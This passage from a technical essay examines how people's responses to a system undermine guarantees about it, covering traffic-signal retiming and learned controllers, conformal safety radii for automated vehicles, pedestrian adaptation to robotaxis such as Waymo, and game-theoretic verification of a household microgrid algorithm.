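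The same signal policy and the same number of drivers can therefore produce two different journey times, which the basic theory of performative prediction does not allow for. A guarantee would have to cover both journey times, or the world model would have to include traffic from earlier in the day.

### How much larger networks lose

Simulations of larger networks give conflicting results on whether repeated retiming does much harm. Taale reviews a 1999 study by Wong and colleagues in which repeated retiming raised total travel time by 7 per cent, while a method that accounted for drivers' response when searching for timings reduced it by 4 per cent.

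Lee and Machemehl (1997), in *Global, Local and Iterative Searches*, simulated part of Austin, Texas, with 27 signalised junctions. They compared repeated retiming with two search methods that recalculated drivers' routes for each timing they tried. One method made small improvements step by step, and the other, simulated annealing, sometimes accepted a worse timing to avoid getting stuck. Retiming usually found good timings, and much faster than simulated annealing did. But with Webster's formula and random starting times, both retiming and the step-by-step search ended with poor timings. In their larger 1999 study, which took 3,520 simulations, retiming gave the lowest total travel time in most of the realistic cases.

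That later result is compatible with Dickson's. The best timing, by definition, can't be worse than the one retiming settles on, so if retiming beat the other methods, they must have failed to find the best timing. It is hard to find because a large network can have many timings that no small change would improve.

Studies of P0 also give mixed results. Taale cites a 1987 simulation of a realistic British network. In that simulation, P0 caused the least delay in heavy congestion, while Webster's method, which gives more green time to more heavily loaded approaches, did best in light congestion. Van Vuren and Van Vliet concluded in 1992 that minimising delay for current traffic worked best on realistic networks, despite its theoretical drawbacks. The loss from ignoring route choice may therefore be small in many cities, but engineers would have to model each network to find out.

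All of these comparisons come from simulations, in which a formula determines how drivers respond. Smith called for careful trials on real roads. Such a trial would have to time whole journeys, including those on nearby routes that the new signals do not control, and continue until drivers had settled into new habits. In the worked example, a trial that measured only waits at the junction would have made the wrong timing look better.

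### Learned signals and navigation services

More recent controllers use reinforcement learning to set signals, usually after training in a traffic simulator. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) compares such controllers on an artificial grid of 16 junctions and on real road networks, including one from the Ingolstadt region of Germany. In the simulations, incidents disrupt the roads and drivers can change route based on current congestion.

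A test in which drivers reroute around incidents is more demanding than one in which every car keeps to a fixed route. But those drivers are reacting to something the signals did not cause, whereas commuters who discover over several weeks that new signals have made a route quicker are responding to the controller itself. A controller could handle the incidents well and still draw too much traffic onto a short route.

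Training can also give very little weight to what drivers will do the next day. One of the controllers in the study, MPLight, has a discount factor of 0.99, so each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1 per cent. If it acts every ten seconds, a traffic jam an hour later has less than 3 per cent of the weight of one now, and a jam the next day has practically none. Developers who added next-day route changes to the simulator would therefore also have to judge the controller by how traffic flows after drivers have settled on their routes.

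MPLight's training reward derives from max-pressure control, a rule that sets green times by comparing the queues before and after a junction. *Traffic control which maximises network throughput* (2019) shows that when drivers choose their own routes, a continuous version of max-pressure can let through less traffic than the network could carry, while another signal control policy, P0, achieves the maximum in the network studied. A controller trained on the same measure might have this weakness too.

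Researchers could measure how much route choice changes a learned controller's benefit by running it once with drivers' original routes and again after drivers have settled into new ones. The first retiming in the worked example would save two seconds per car with the original routes but add eight seconds per car with the new ones.

Another approach is to control routes as well as signals. *Joint Optimization of Traffic Signal Control and Vehicle Routing* (2023) trains learning programs to do both together. It cites a 1977 finding by Akçelik and Maher that combining route control with signal control can turn a user equilibrium into a system optimum. In the worked example, this would cut the average journey to 6.28 minutes, but more than half the drivers would have to take a route over a minute longer than the alternative. The operator of an automated fleet could order its cars to take the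 slower route, but people using a navigation app could ignore the advice, so a guarantee for the combined system would need an assumption about how many of them follow it.

Navigation services give drivers better information about travel times. In a 1995 study that Taale reviews, Nihan and colleagues found that a network with a single equilibrium can acquire several, some of them unstable, if drivers perceive travel times precisely enough. A signal controller that engineers verified for drivers with only a rough idea of travel times might therefore behave differently once most drivers follow live directions.

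Drivers with live directions can also change route within minutes, while commuters who learn from experience may take weeks. Signals and drivers could therefore adjust to each other during a single rush hour. If many drivers use the same navigation service, they may all switch at about the same time, as batteries do when they follow the same live price.

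## Pedestrians and drivers around an automated vehicle

A pedestrian about to step in front of an automated car responds to it within a second or two, whereas drivers choosing a route respond to a controller over minutes or weeks. A wrong guess by the pedestrian or the car can be fatal. The car's controller predicts where the people around it will go and plans a path that stays clear of them. No prediction is exact, so the path must leave room for error. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, gives a distance to leave and the probability that it will be enough.

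### From recorded walks to a safety radius

The engineers start with any program that predicts a pedestrian's path, for example straight ahead at walking pace. They then record how some real pedestrians move near the car. These recordings are the calibration trajectories. Each one gets an error score, the largest distance at any moment between where the pedestrian was and where the program expected them to be. Suppose that nine pedestrians produce these scores, in metres:

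0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2

The engineers want a radius that will cover the next pedestrian with a probability of at least 80 per cent. With N scores and a permitted failure probability α, they rank the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which is called a quantile. Here N is 9 and α is 0.2, so they take the eighth score, which gives a radius of 0.9 metres. The car must always stay at least 0.9 metres plus its normal safety gap away from the pedestrian's predicted position.

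This works because the tenth pedestrian's score, if it arose in the same way as the other nine, is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It exceeds 0.9 only if it comes ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 20 per cent. The result does not depend on any theory of how people walk, and it holds even if the prediction program is poor, because a poor program produces larger scores and therefore a larger radius. Stricter guarantees require more recordings, at least 99 for a 99 per cent guarantee and at least 999,999 for a failure probability of one in a million.

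The argument requires the ten scores to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any result. Independent recordings made under the same conditions are exchangeable, but the engineers change the conditions when they use the radius. They recorded the nine pedestrians while the car followed its old policy, and the tenth will meet a car that follows a new one.

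Suppose the new policy passes closer, and everybody steps 0.4 metres further aside than before. A radius of 0.9 metres then covers only people whose score would have been 0.5 or less under the old policy. That is five places out of ten, so the guarantee falls from 80 per cent to 50 per cent. The engineers could record more pedestrians under the new policy, but the new scores would give a new radius, which would change the policy again.

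### Carrying the guarantee from one policy to the next

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this circle by limiting how far a policy update can move people and adding that distance to the radius. Their method works in rounds:

1. The engineers choose an initial radius that they know to be safe, such as 2 metres.
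2. The planner finds the cheapest plan that stays clear of every path within that radius of the prediction.
3. The car drives this plan many times, and the engineers record how people move.
4. From the new scores, the engineers calculate the quantile q, which is a valid radius for the policy that the car has just followed.
5. They work out how far people's paths could shift under the next policy, add this to q, and give the planner the result as its new radius.

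Step 4 uses a slightly stricter quantile in case the recordings are unrepresentative by chance. With 1,000 runs, a 90 per cent target and 95 per cent confidence in the sample, this is roughly the 94th percentile instead of the 90th.

Step 5 depends on a sensitivity bound, β. If no action in the new plan differs from the old one by more than d, then nobody's path moves by more than βd. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive β by assuming that both the car and the people around it follow Lipschitz rules. A rule is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its input. A different action moves the car, the car's new position moves the pedestrian at the next step, and the pedestrian's new position affects every step after that. Over T steps,

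A = L₁(1 + L₂ + L₂² + … + L₂^(T−1))

β = (L₃A + L₄)(1 + L₅ + L₅² + … + L₅^(T−1))

L₁ and L₂ bound how strongly the car's next position depends on its action and its current position. L₃, L₄ and L₅ bound how strongly the pedestrian's next position depends on the car's position, the car's action and the pedestrian's own position.

The new radius depends on how much the plan changes, and the plan depends on the new radius. One solution is to try different radii, compute the plan for each, and keep the smallest that is large enough. A quicker one assumes that the plan changes by at most L per metre of radius. People's paths then move by at most κ = βL metres for each metre by which the radius changes. If r is the old radius and κ is below 1, the smallest safe new radius is

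(q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q is at most r

(q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q is greater than r

With r at 2 metres, q at 0.9 metres and κ at 0.2, the new radius is 1.08 metres. The radius has shrunk by 0.92 metres, so people's paths may shift by up to 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.18 metres, and 0.9 + 0.18 = 1.08. If q stays at 0.9 metres, the next two radii are 0.93 and 0.91 metres.

The guarantee holds in each round, even before the radius settles. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 90 per cent of encounters under the new policy will be safe, provided that the planner can find a plan. That confidence applies to each round separately. Over 20 rounds, the 5 per cent chances of failure add up to 100 per cent, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that all 20 radii are valid. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent fixes this and, with 1,000 runs per round, only requires using the 96th percentile instead of the 94th.

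The radius provably converges if κ is below one third, the same type of condition as for repeated retraining. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance from the final radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is one half when κ is 0.2. If the radius only shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for every κ below 1.

### A simulated pedestrian and five simulated drones

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car and pedestrian who meet for five seconds. The pedestrian walks at a steady speed and moves away from the car more strongly as it gets closer. The prediction program deliberately leaves out this retreat. The target was 90 per cent, with 1,000 runs in each round, and the car had to keep a distance of 0.8. (The simulation does not specify units, but they can be read as metres.)

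The radius shrank from its initial maximum to about 0.78, and the pedestrian stayed within it at least 90 per cent of the time. When a planner recalibrated each round without adding the allowance, its coverage (the share of pedestrians who stay within the radius) fell almost to zero at first and recovered only once the radius had settled. This is probably because the first, very cautious policy kept the car so far away that the pedestrian hardly reacted. Calibrating on those recordings gave a small radius, so the car drove closer and the pedestrian retreated much further than before. Planners that calibrated only once used a radius of about 0.54. Their coverage was also close to zero, although they did better on the driving objective.

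A pedestrian can leave the radius without being hit. The pedestrian here always retreats, so departures from the predicted path tend to be away from the car. A pedestrian who steps towards a car because it has slowed down would be a harder test.

The formula for β is also far too conservative to use here. The simulation's equations give a value of about 190, even if the car and the pedestrian always stay at least 0.8 apart. Changing the car's velocity by 0.01 throughout the run would shift its final position by only 0.05, but the planner would have to add 1.9 to the radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be far too conservative for even moderately long runs. They suggest estimating the sensitivity instead, by trying a range of radii and taking the steepest change observed. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real street the engineers would have to drive with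 small radii before they knew whether those radii were safe.

The second test used quadcopters, small drones with four rotors. One drone had to reach its goal among five others. Its radius fell from 8 metres to 3.8 after one update and about 1.0 by the fifth, and its score for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.7. There were no collisions under this method or any of the simpler rules. The other drones had learned to fly among neighbours that avoid collisions, so they barely changed their behaviour when the policy changed. The test therefore shows that the method can remove unnecessary caution, but provides little evidence about whether it prevents accidents. It also used κ = 0.6, for which convergence is not guaranteed. The radius may have settled anyway because it started so large and kept shrinking.

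In both cases, the guarantee allows one in ten encounters to fall outside the radius. A city car meets many pedestrians a day, so a real operator would need a far smaller α and far more recordings in each round.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) extends the approach to controllers that use control barrier functions, which restrict each action so that the system cannot approach an unsafe state too quickly. It again adds an offset for the policy change and assumes a bound on how much the effects of two policies can differ.

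### Recalibrating until behaviour settles

An engineer who has no estimate of β can keep recalibrating. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, start with a vehicle that leaves no extra room for prediction errors. They record how other road users respond, calculate new safety distances, adjust the current distances most of the way towards the new ones, and repeat until the distances hardly change. Following the theory of Perdomo and colleagues, they prove that the distances converge if the responses are not too sensitive.

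Their guarantee applies only at the end point, where using the safety distances no longer changes the behaviour that produced them. In one set of simulations, 20 per cent of trips succeeded in the initial round, when the vehicles ignored each other, 88 per cent in the next, and 97 per cent three rounds after that. Failures in the early rounds are harmless in a simulator but could hurt people on a street. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with a large radius and providing a guarantee for every round.

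Binny and Dixit compared four planners. A trip counted as a success if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and nobody collided.

| Planner | Collisions, two vehicles | Successes, two vehicles | Collisions, three vehicles | Successes, three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for error | 43.0% | 57.0% | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.0% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly | 0.5% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
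| Calibrated repeatedly, predictor retrained | 1.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 9.6 per cent seems to be the relative gain from 88.5 to 97 per cent, or 8.5 percentage points. The improvement came from retraining the prediction program, since repeated calibration alone did slightly worse than a single calibration with three vehicles.

The single calibration made the predicted regions too large with two vehicles and too small with three. With two, only 0.3 per cent of positions fell outside the regions, although the target allowed 15 per cent, and the vehicle was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. With three, 40 per cent fell outside, although the target allowed only 10 per cent. Engineers therefore can't assume that an outdated calibration will err towards caution.

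With three vehicles, repeated calibration without retraining met the stopping rule after four rounds, but when Binny and Dixit let it continue, the safety distances began to change again. They conclude that its end point was unstable. The guarantee would then apply to a state that the system soon leaves, and a rule that stops calibration after one small change cannot detect this.

In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) also guarantee each update, but for teams of robots that calculate their safety margins by exchanging messages with neighbours. Robots on the same mission influence each other, so their errors are not independent, and the method combines the errors into a single score per mission for each type of robot. The same caution would apply to a crowd at a crossing, because five people who follow each other into the road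 are closer to one observation than to five.

In one simulation, six drones of two types carried a load together, and the margin had to cover the difference between each drone's commanded and actual lifting force. After five rounds of 500 missions, the margins were large enough in 99.9 per cent of missions for one type and 96.1 per cent for the other, against a target of 90 per cent. The sensitivity bounds, 0.11 and 0.32, were small enough to be useful. Cherenson and Panagou could calculate them because they knew the drones' control rules and assumed limits on the force errors, but nobody has a comparable specification for a pedestrian.

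### A response rule that never changes

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues model a pedestrian's next position as a function of the current positions, the car's action and the pedestrian's own intentions. The function is unknown but stays the same in every round. Their method therefore covers pedestrians' reactions to the car, as long as those reactions are smooth.

Real reactions often aren't smooth. A person at the kerb either goes or waits, and a car arriving a tenth of a second later may change that decision. That tiny change in the car's plan then shifts the person's path by several metres, more than any reasonable β allows. Across many pedestrians the effect is smaller, since a small change in the plan alters only a few people's decisions. A bound on the probability of a violation, like the one Zhu and Han use, would suit this case better than a bound on every path.

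A more basic problem is that people can keep adapting to the car after its policy has settled. The allowance for the next round is β multiplied by the change in policy, so it approaches zero as the policy settles. But a car is easiest to learn about when it drives the same way every day. If pedestrians discover over several months that it always stops for them, their behaviour changes while the policy does not, and the method adds nothing to the radius. The published algorithm also stops collecting data once the radius and the policy have almost stopped changing, which may be before most people have had time to learn how the car behaves.

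Repeated recalibration would help because each new set of recordings reflects people's current habits, though the radius would still lag one round behind those habits. If the engineers knew that changing habits could add at most 5 centimetres to anyone's score between the recordings and the next round, they could add 5 centimetres to the radius and restore the guarantee. They cannot get that number from recordings made before deployment, for the same reason that data from before deployment could not be used to determine how many batteries investors would build.

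Learning can also change κ. Suppose the radius needed to cover pedestrians is 0.5 metres plus 0.2 metres for each metre of radius the car uses, because people walk more freely around a cautious car. The radius settles at 0.625 metres, since 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.625. If people learn to rely on the car's caution and the 0.2 rises to 0.6, the radius doubles to 1.25 metres. If it rises above 1, no radius is large enough. The planner eventually finds no acceptable plan, and the guarantee no longer applies because it assumed a plan exists.

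### Millard-Ball's game of chicken

There is a good argument that pedestrians will learn to expect automated vehicles to give way. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models an encounter between a pedestrian and an automated vehicle at a crossing without a traffic light as a game of chicken, in which each side does better if the other gives way but a crash is the worst outcome for both. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university at the time, the model suggests that pedestrians will be able to act "with impunity" because automated vehicles are risk-averse by design.

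Some invented numbers show the incentive. Suppose that stepping out now saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and that she would wait a million seconds, or about 12 days, to avoid being hit. If the car fails to stop with probability p, stepping out is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × 10 > p × 1,000,000

so p has to be below about one in 100,000. If she thinks that a human driver would fail to stop once in 1,000 times, she waits. If an automated car fails once in a million times, she goes. A published guarantee that the car almost never hits anyone could therefore encourage the behaviour that makes the guarantee harder to keep.

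A car that travels at 50 km/h, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 17 metres to stop. A proof that it never hits anyone might assume that people step out at least 20 metres ahead of it. If they learn to step out only 10 metres ahead, the car can no longer always stop in time, and it would have to slow to about 38 km/h to make the proof valid again. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball thinks that the vehicles' strategic disadvantage could slow them down in cities and discourage people from adopting them. He imagines Manhattan in 2050 with its traffic at a standstill while pedestrians cross wherever they like, but he also sees a possible benefit, because this could lead to neighbourhoods designed for walking.

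The argument holds only if people can recognise an automated car and know how it will behave. The Register (2016) explains that pedestrians either already know that automated cars will defer to them or will learn this by encountering them. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that as long as human drivers share the road, people may wait because they are unsure who is driving. This matters less for robotaxis with conspicuous sensors and company markings than for private cars.

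The car must also actually give way. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, argues that manufacturers will have little choice, because hitting a pedestrian would cause them enormous legal problems. But a company can make its cars stop later or move off sooner, and so be more assertive, without making them hit people.

### What people do around real automated cars

Surveys support Millard-Ball's view of what people expect. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians respond to automated trucks, summarises a 2022 survey of 493 people in Australia. Respondents said they were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers, and thought it less dangerous. In a Chinese survey of 589 people, those who trusted automated vehicles more were more willing to cross. Both findings come from questionnaires, and people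 may be more careful in front of a moving car.

*Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) reviews several experiments, which disagree about whether people take more risks around automated vehicles. In one from 2022, participants expected automated vehicles to give way more readily than human-driven ones and took more risks around them, but a 2020 study found no clear difference. In a 2016 study by Rothenbücher and colleagues, most pedestrians stepped out without hesitation in front of a car that seemed to have no driver. They were more cautious when it drove aggressively, so a more assertive driving policy may reduce risk-taking.

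The closest test of the game is *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), in which 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a real automated car. A human operator, required by law, could stop the car in an emergency and had to do so three times. In each case, the participant said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. In the model that best fitted the participants' choices, a crash was only as bad as losing 3 seconds. People value their safety far more than that, so the participants presumably didn't believe the car would hit them.

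This is good evidence that some people will exploit a car once they are sure it will stop. It is weaker evidence about ordinary streets, where people have only the car's own behaviour to assure them that it will. Each crossing also took only a minute or two. A test of adaptation would need to follow the same people for months, and neither this experiment nor the surveys did so.

Recent experience with Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and other American cities, casts doubt on the premise that the cars always yield. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post recorded Waymo cars driving past him more than a dozen times while he was trying to use a marked crossing. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?*, he could make a car stop by darting into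 the road, but he did not want to cross that way. A pedestrian in his position might learn to wait, or that only a sudden move works. The second lesson would be much more dangerous, and it would come from a driving policy that sometimes fails to stop for people who wait.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, including six in which the Waymo was giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle. When a Waymo did make a mistake, it was almost always too cautious. Some of the drivers who hit a Waymo from behind may have expected it to keep moving, as a human driver would have. If so, these crashes should become rarer as drivers get used to Waymos. But 24 of the 48 happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop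 sign or red light, where a human driver would also have stopped. The data cover seven months and include no trend or comparison group, so they cannot show whether drivers are adapting.

Waymo estimates that its cars have 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. That is reassuring about safety so far, but pedestrians may still be adapting to the cars. If they step out more boldly and the cars brake in time, injuries stay low while the margin for error shrinks. A better measure of adaptation would be the monthly rate of hard braking for pedestrians per thousand miles, compared across districts where the cars arrived at different times. If people are learning to rely on the cars, the rate should rise first in the districts that have had them longest.

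The company is also changing its policy. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), the cars have become more assertive and less patient with pedestrians. This might discourage people from stepping out, as in the 2016 experiment. But at first, a pedestrian who has learned over several months that Waymos stop will step out in front of one that is now slower to stop. A sensitivity bound that depends only on the car's present movements does not cover this, because the pedestrian's behaviour depends on how the cars drove in previous months.

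## A household energy algorithm verified as a game

The safety methods for automated cars limit how much people's behaviour can change, but they do not explain why it changes. Engineers can instead specify what people can do and what they want, and have a program work out how they will behave. The result is a strategic environment model, a world model in which the other parties act to serve their own goals. One research team used this approach to check an algorithm for sharing electricity among households. The algorithm had done well in simulations, but only because every simulated household obeyed it.

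### Three models of the same two households

An invented example shows how the choice of model changes the answer. Two neighbours have home batteries. Every day, each of them either follows the grid operator's schedule or chases the live price. The table gives the first household's daily earnings, then the second's:

| | Second follows | Second chases |
|---|---|---|
| First follows | €3, €3 | €0, €2 |
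| First chases | €2, €0 | €1, €1 |

If both batteries follow the schedule, the operator saves on reserves and shares the savings with their owners. If only one chases the price, the operator uses the other to cancel its swings, which wears out that other battery and leaves its owner with nothing. If both chase the price, they overshoot and earn little. The specification requires the street's cable to stay within its limit, and the batteries violate it only when both chase the price.

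The simplest model gives each household fixed probabilities. Suppose a trial shows that each of the two households chases the price on 5 per cent of days, independently of the other. Both then chase it on 0.25 per cent of days, which meets a specification that allows an overload on 1 per cent of days. This is easy to compute, but the result depends on the 5 per cent rate staying the same.

A worst-case model assigns no probabilities to the households' choices and lets them do anything the rules allow. Both could chase every day, so the specification fails and the operator has to install a thicker cable. If a worst-case proof does succeed, it also covers people who learn or game the system, provided that the model includes every action they might take. It covers them because an adversary's strategy can depend on everything that has happened so far. But the operator may pay for a thicker cable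 to prevent something that neither household has any reason to do.

In a strategic model, each household does whatever earns it the most. If its neighbour follows the schedule, a household earns €3 by following and €2 by chasing, so two households that both follow the schedule will keep following it. The specification then holds with the existing cable. This conclusion depends on the earnings in the table and on both households following the schedule at the start.

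Engineers can combine these models. *PRISM-games* (Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche, 2017) describes a model of an automated car in which road statistics determine how often a hazard appears, and the hazard then behaves as an adversary.

They also compare the computing effort. If only one side has choices, such as an adversary facing a fixed controller, the time needed to find its best strategy grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. With two opposing sides, the problem is in the class NP ∩ coNP, and nobody knows a polynomial method for it. Still, Parker (2024) reports in *PRISM-games*, a set of slides with the same main title, that turn-based games with about ten million states are easy to solve.

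### Hildmann and Saffre's algorithm

In 2011 Hildmann and Saffre proposed an algorithm for a microgrid, a neighbourhood that generates electricity locally to meet its own demand. Chen, Forejt and colleagues modelled the algorithm as a game in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (2012) and published an extended version of the paper in 2013.

A day has 16 steps of an hour and a half each. In each step, a distribution manager contacts one household at random. If that household has nothing running, it may have a new load to start, with a probability that follows a daily demand curve. A load runs for one to four steps.

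In each step, the price of running a load equals the number of loads running, so one load costs 1, two cost 4 in total, and three cost 9. A household with a new load starts it if the price is within an agreed limit, and otherwise starts it with an agreed probability, P_start.

Chen and colleagues set the limit at 1.5. In the published code, PRISM's *Microgrid Demand Side Management*, the price of a new load is one more than the number of loads already running, so a household can start a load freely only when nothing else is running.

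A household's value in each step is the load it is running divided by the cost of running it. This is 1 if its load runs alone, ½ if one other load is running, and 0 if it is running nothing. Hildmann and Saffre's simulations showed that the algorithm cut peak demand and total cost significantly and still gave households good value, as long as every household followed it.

But a household has a reason not to hold back. Suppose household A has a load running and the manager contacts household B. If B holds back, A's value is 1 and B's is 0. If B starts its load anyway, each has a value of ½ and the total cost rises from 1 to 4. In the code, holding back also means that B gives up the load altogether. In a group of seven, B then waits seven steps on average for the manager to contact it again.

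### Putting a question to the game

Chen and colleagues modelled the microgrid as a stochastic multiplayer game. In each state, one player chooses an action, and chance then determines the next state. A state consists of the time, how long each load still has to run and whose turn it is. The game covers three days, or 48 steps.

To ask precise questions about these games, they devised a logic called rPATL, short for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. One question about the microgrid, lightly simplified, is

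⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ R{value} max=? [F time = end]

The double brackets name a coalition, here households 1 and 2. `R{value} max=?` specifies the largest expected total of a reward, and `F time = end` means the total runs until the game ends. Together, they give the highest expected total value that households 1 and 2 can guarantee themselves over the three days, whatever everyone else does. Chen and colleagues divided this total by the number of households in the coalition.

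The words "whatever everyone else does" mean that any number of players can be treated as two, the coalition and its opponents. PRISM-games, the program used to answer these questions, in effect works backwards from the end of the game. At each state, it takes the highest available value if a coalition member moves, the lowest if an opponent moves, and the average if chance decides. A state that leads with equal probability to states worth 10 and 6 is therefore worth 8. If an opponent can choose between that state and one worth 7, the opponent's state is worth 7.

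The program repeats this calculation until the values almost stop changing, but they can still be far from correct at that point. For example, a system with a 0.0001 probability of reaching its target in each step is certain to reach it eventually, but the calculated probability rises so slowly that a program with a tolerance of 0.001 would stop near zero. Šimaitis (2013), a member of the team, warns in his doctoral thesis, *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, that the stopping tests he used do not guarantee a correct result. This matters little for the microgrid, where the game always ends after 48 steps, but a controller that runs indefinitely would need one of the newer methods that also bound the error.

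### What happens when households comply or deviate

With every household following the algorithm, nobody has a choice to make and the game becomes an ordinary probabilistic model. Chen and colleagues used it to find the P_start that gives households the highest average value:

| Households | Best P_start | States in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 5,302 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 33,528 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 178,272 |
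| 5 | 0.65 | 743,904 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 2,384,369 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 6,241,312 |

A P_start of 1 means that households ignore the price limit. With two households, that is the best rule, so neither can cheat by ignoring the limit. In larger groups, everyone does better if households sometimes hold back. With six or seven households, the best rule is to give up 40 per cent of the loads that arrive when the price is above the limit.

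Chen and colleagues then let some households choose whether to respect the limit. They found that a household acting alone, or a small coalition, could guarantee its members a higher average value than any larger coalition could. They published the values only as a graph, so it is hard to tell exactly how large the advantage is.

The result is convincing for a single household. In the published three-household code, every household can choose its actions, and the query counts every household outside the coalition as an opponent. The value for a lone deviator is therefore what it can secure even if its neighbours do their best to reduce it. Real neighbours would mostly not try to, so a real deviator should do at least as well.

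The comparison between small and large coalitions is less secure. Both papers define a coalition's value as the sum of its members' values. If three loads are running and two belong to the coalition, the sum is ⅔, or ⅓ per member. The published code and Šimaitis's thesis give the same coalition a total of ⅓, or ⅙ per member. The two definitions agree for one household, but the second gives larger coalitions a lower value whenever their members' loads overlap. Part of the apparent disadvantage of large coalitions may come from this second definition.

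### Letting the manager cancel loads

The proposed remedy lets the manager cancel one load in each step if the cost is above the limit. In the revised game, the best option is for all households to cooperate, and small coalitions can no longer guarantee themselves more by deviating.

The evidence for the remedy is weaker than the evidence for the problem. In the code, the manager chooses which load to cancel, and any query about a coalition treats the manager as one of its opponents. The calculation therefore assumes that the manager always cancels whichever load hurts the deviators most. A real manager would struggle to work out who was cheating, because with P_start at 0.6, honest households also start 60 per cent of their loads when the price is too high, and a household that holds back looks the same as one with nothing to run. If the manager picked at random between a deviator's load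 and an honest one, it would cancel the honest load half the time.

The benchmark also favours compliance. According to PRISM's notes on the model files, the value for honest households in both graphs comes from the original algorithm, in which the manager cancels nothing. Under the new rule, honest households would lose some loads as well. In a fairer test, the manager would cancel loads at random and apply the same rule to every household.

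Every household in Hildmann and Saffre's simulations obeyed, so no number of runs could have revealed the original weakness. To reveal it, Chen and colleagues needed only to give the households a choice and a measure of what each option was worth, without any data on how often real households would disobey.

### Simultaneous moves

In the microgrid, the manager contacts one household at a time, so a turn-based model fits. But battery owners who follow a live price act at the same time, and a turn-based model would let one of them see another's move before acting.

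Suppose a household can charge its car in either of two hours, and a hostile neighbour can block one of them. If the neighbour moves second, they can always block the hour the household chose, so the household cannot guarantee any chance of charging. If both choose at the same time, the household can pick an hour by tossing a coin and will succeed half the time. Parker reports this kind of difference for a model of two investors and a market that may bar them from investing. The turn-based version was too pessimistic because the market could respond to decisions it should not have been able to observe.

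PRISM-games can now handle simultaneous moves and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. The game between the two neighbours with batteries has more than one equilibrium. In one, both households follow the schedule and the specification holds. In another, both chase the price and the cable is overloaded every day. Neither gains by returning to the schedule alone, because it would then earn €0 instead of €1. In a third, each household tosses a fair coin to decide whether to follow or chase, and both chase on a quarter of days.

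A proof that the specification holds in equilibrium is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the equilibrium. PRISM-games looks for a Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Here, both households follow the algorithm in that equilibrium, for a total of €6 instead of €2, so the program would report that the specification holds. This choice is sensible for someone programming two robots, who can tell both which equilibrium to play, but optimistic for independent households, since nothing makes them settle on the better one.

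PRISM-games can also compute correlated equilibria, in which the players receive a shared signal and none of them gains by ignoring it. Parker reports that these are 4 to 20 times faster to compute. A signal can help when the players want to act differently from one another. In Lips and Lens's model of smart balancing, a signal naming a single firm to respond would prevent the joint overreactions. But a player who expects the others to ignore a signal may have good reason to ignore it too. If two neighbours each expect the other to chase the price, a message asking both to follow the algorithm won't change what they do.

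Changing the payments to remove the bad equilibrium is safer. Suppose the operator pays €1.50 for battery wear to a household that follows the schedule while its neighbour chases the price. Each household now earns more by following than by chasing, €3 instead of €2 if its neighbour follows and €1.50 instead of €1 if its neighbour chases. The engineers no longer have to predict what each household expects of the other, and if both follow, the operator pays nothing. The households couldn't profit by colluding to collect the payment, since they would earn €3.50 between them instead of the €6 they earn when both follow.

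### When the preferences are wrong

All of this depends on the numbers in the table, and nobody knows exactly what households want. In the microgrid study, a load has the same value at any time of day, but a family that wants to cook dinner cares about the time. A model can also leave out a source of income, such as the make-whole payments to JPMorgan's gas plants.

Engineers can at least calculate how wrong the preferences can be before the conclusion changes. In the battery example, as long as a lone chaser earns less than €3 a day, the best response to a neighbour who follows is to follow too. In the table, a lone chaser earns €2, which leaves a margin of €1 a day. If more volatile live prices let a lone chaser earn €3.20, both following would no longer be an equilibrium. The operator can track what a battery would earn from the live price, and may then notice the incentive before anyone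 acts on it.

### Households that are still learning

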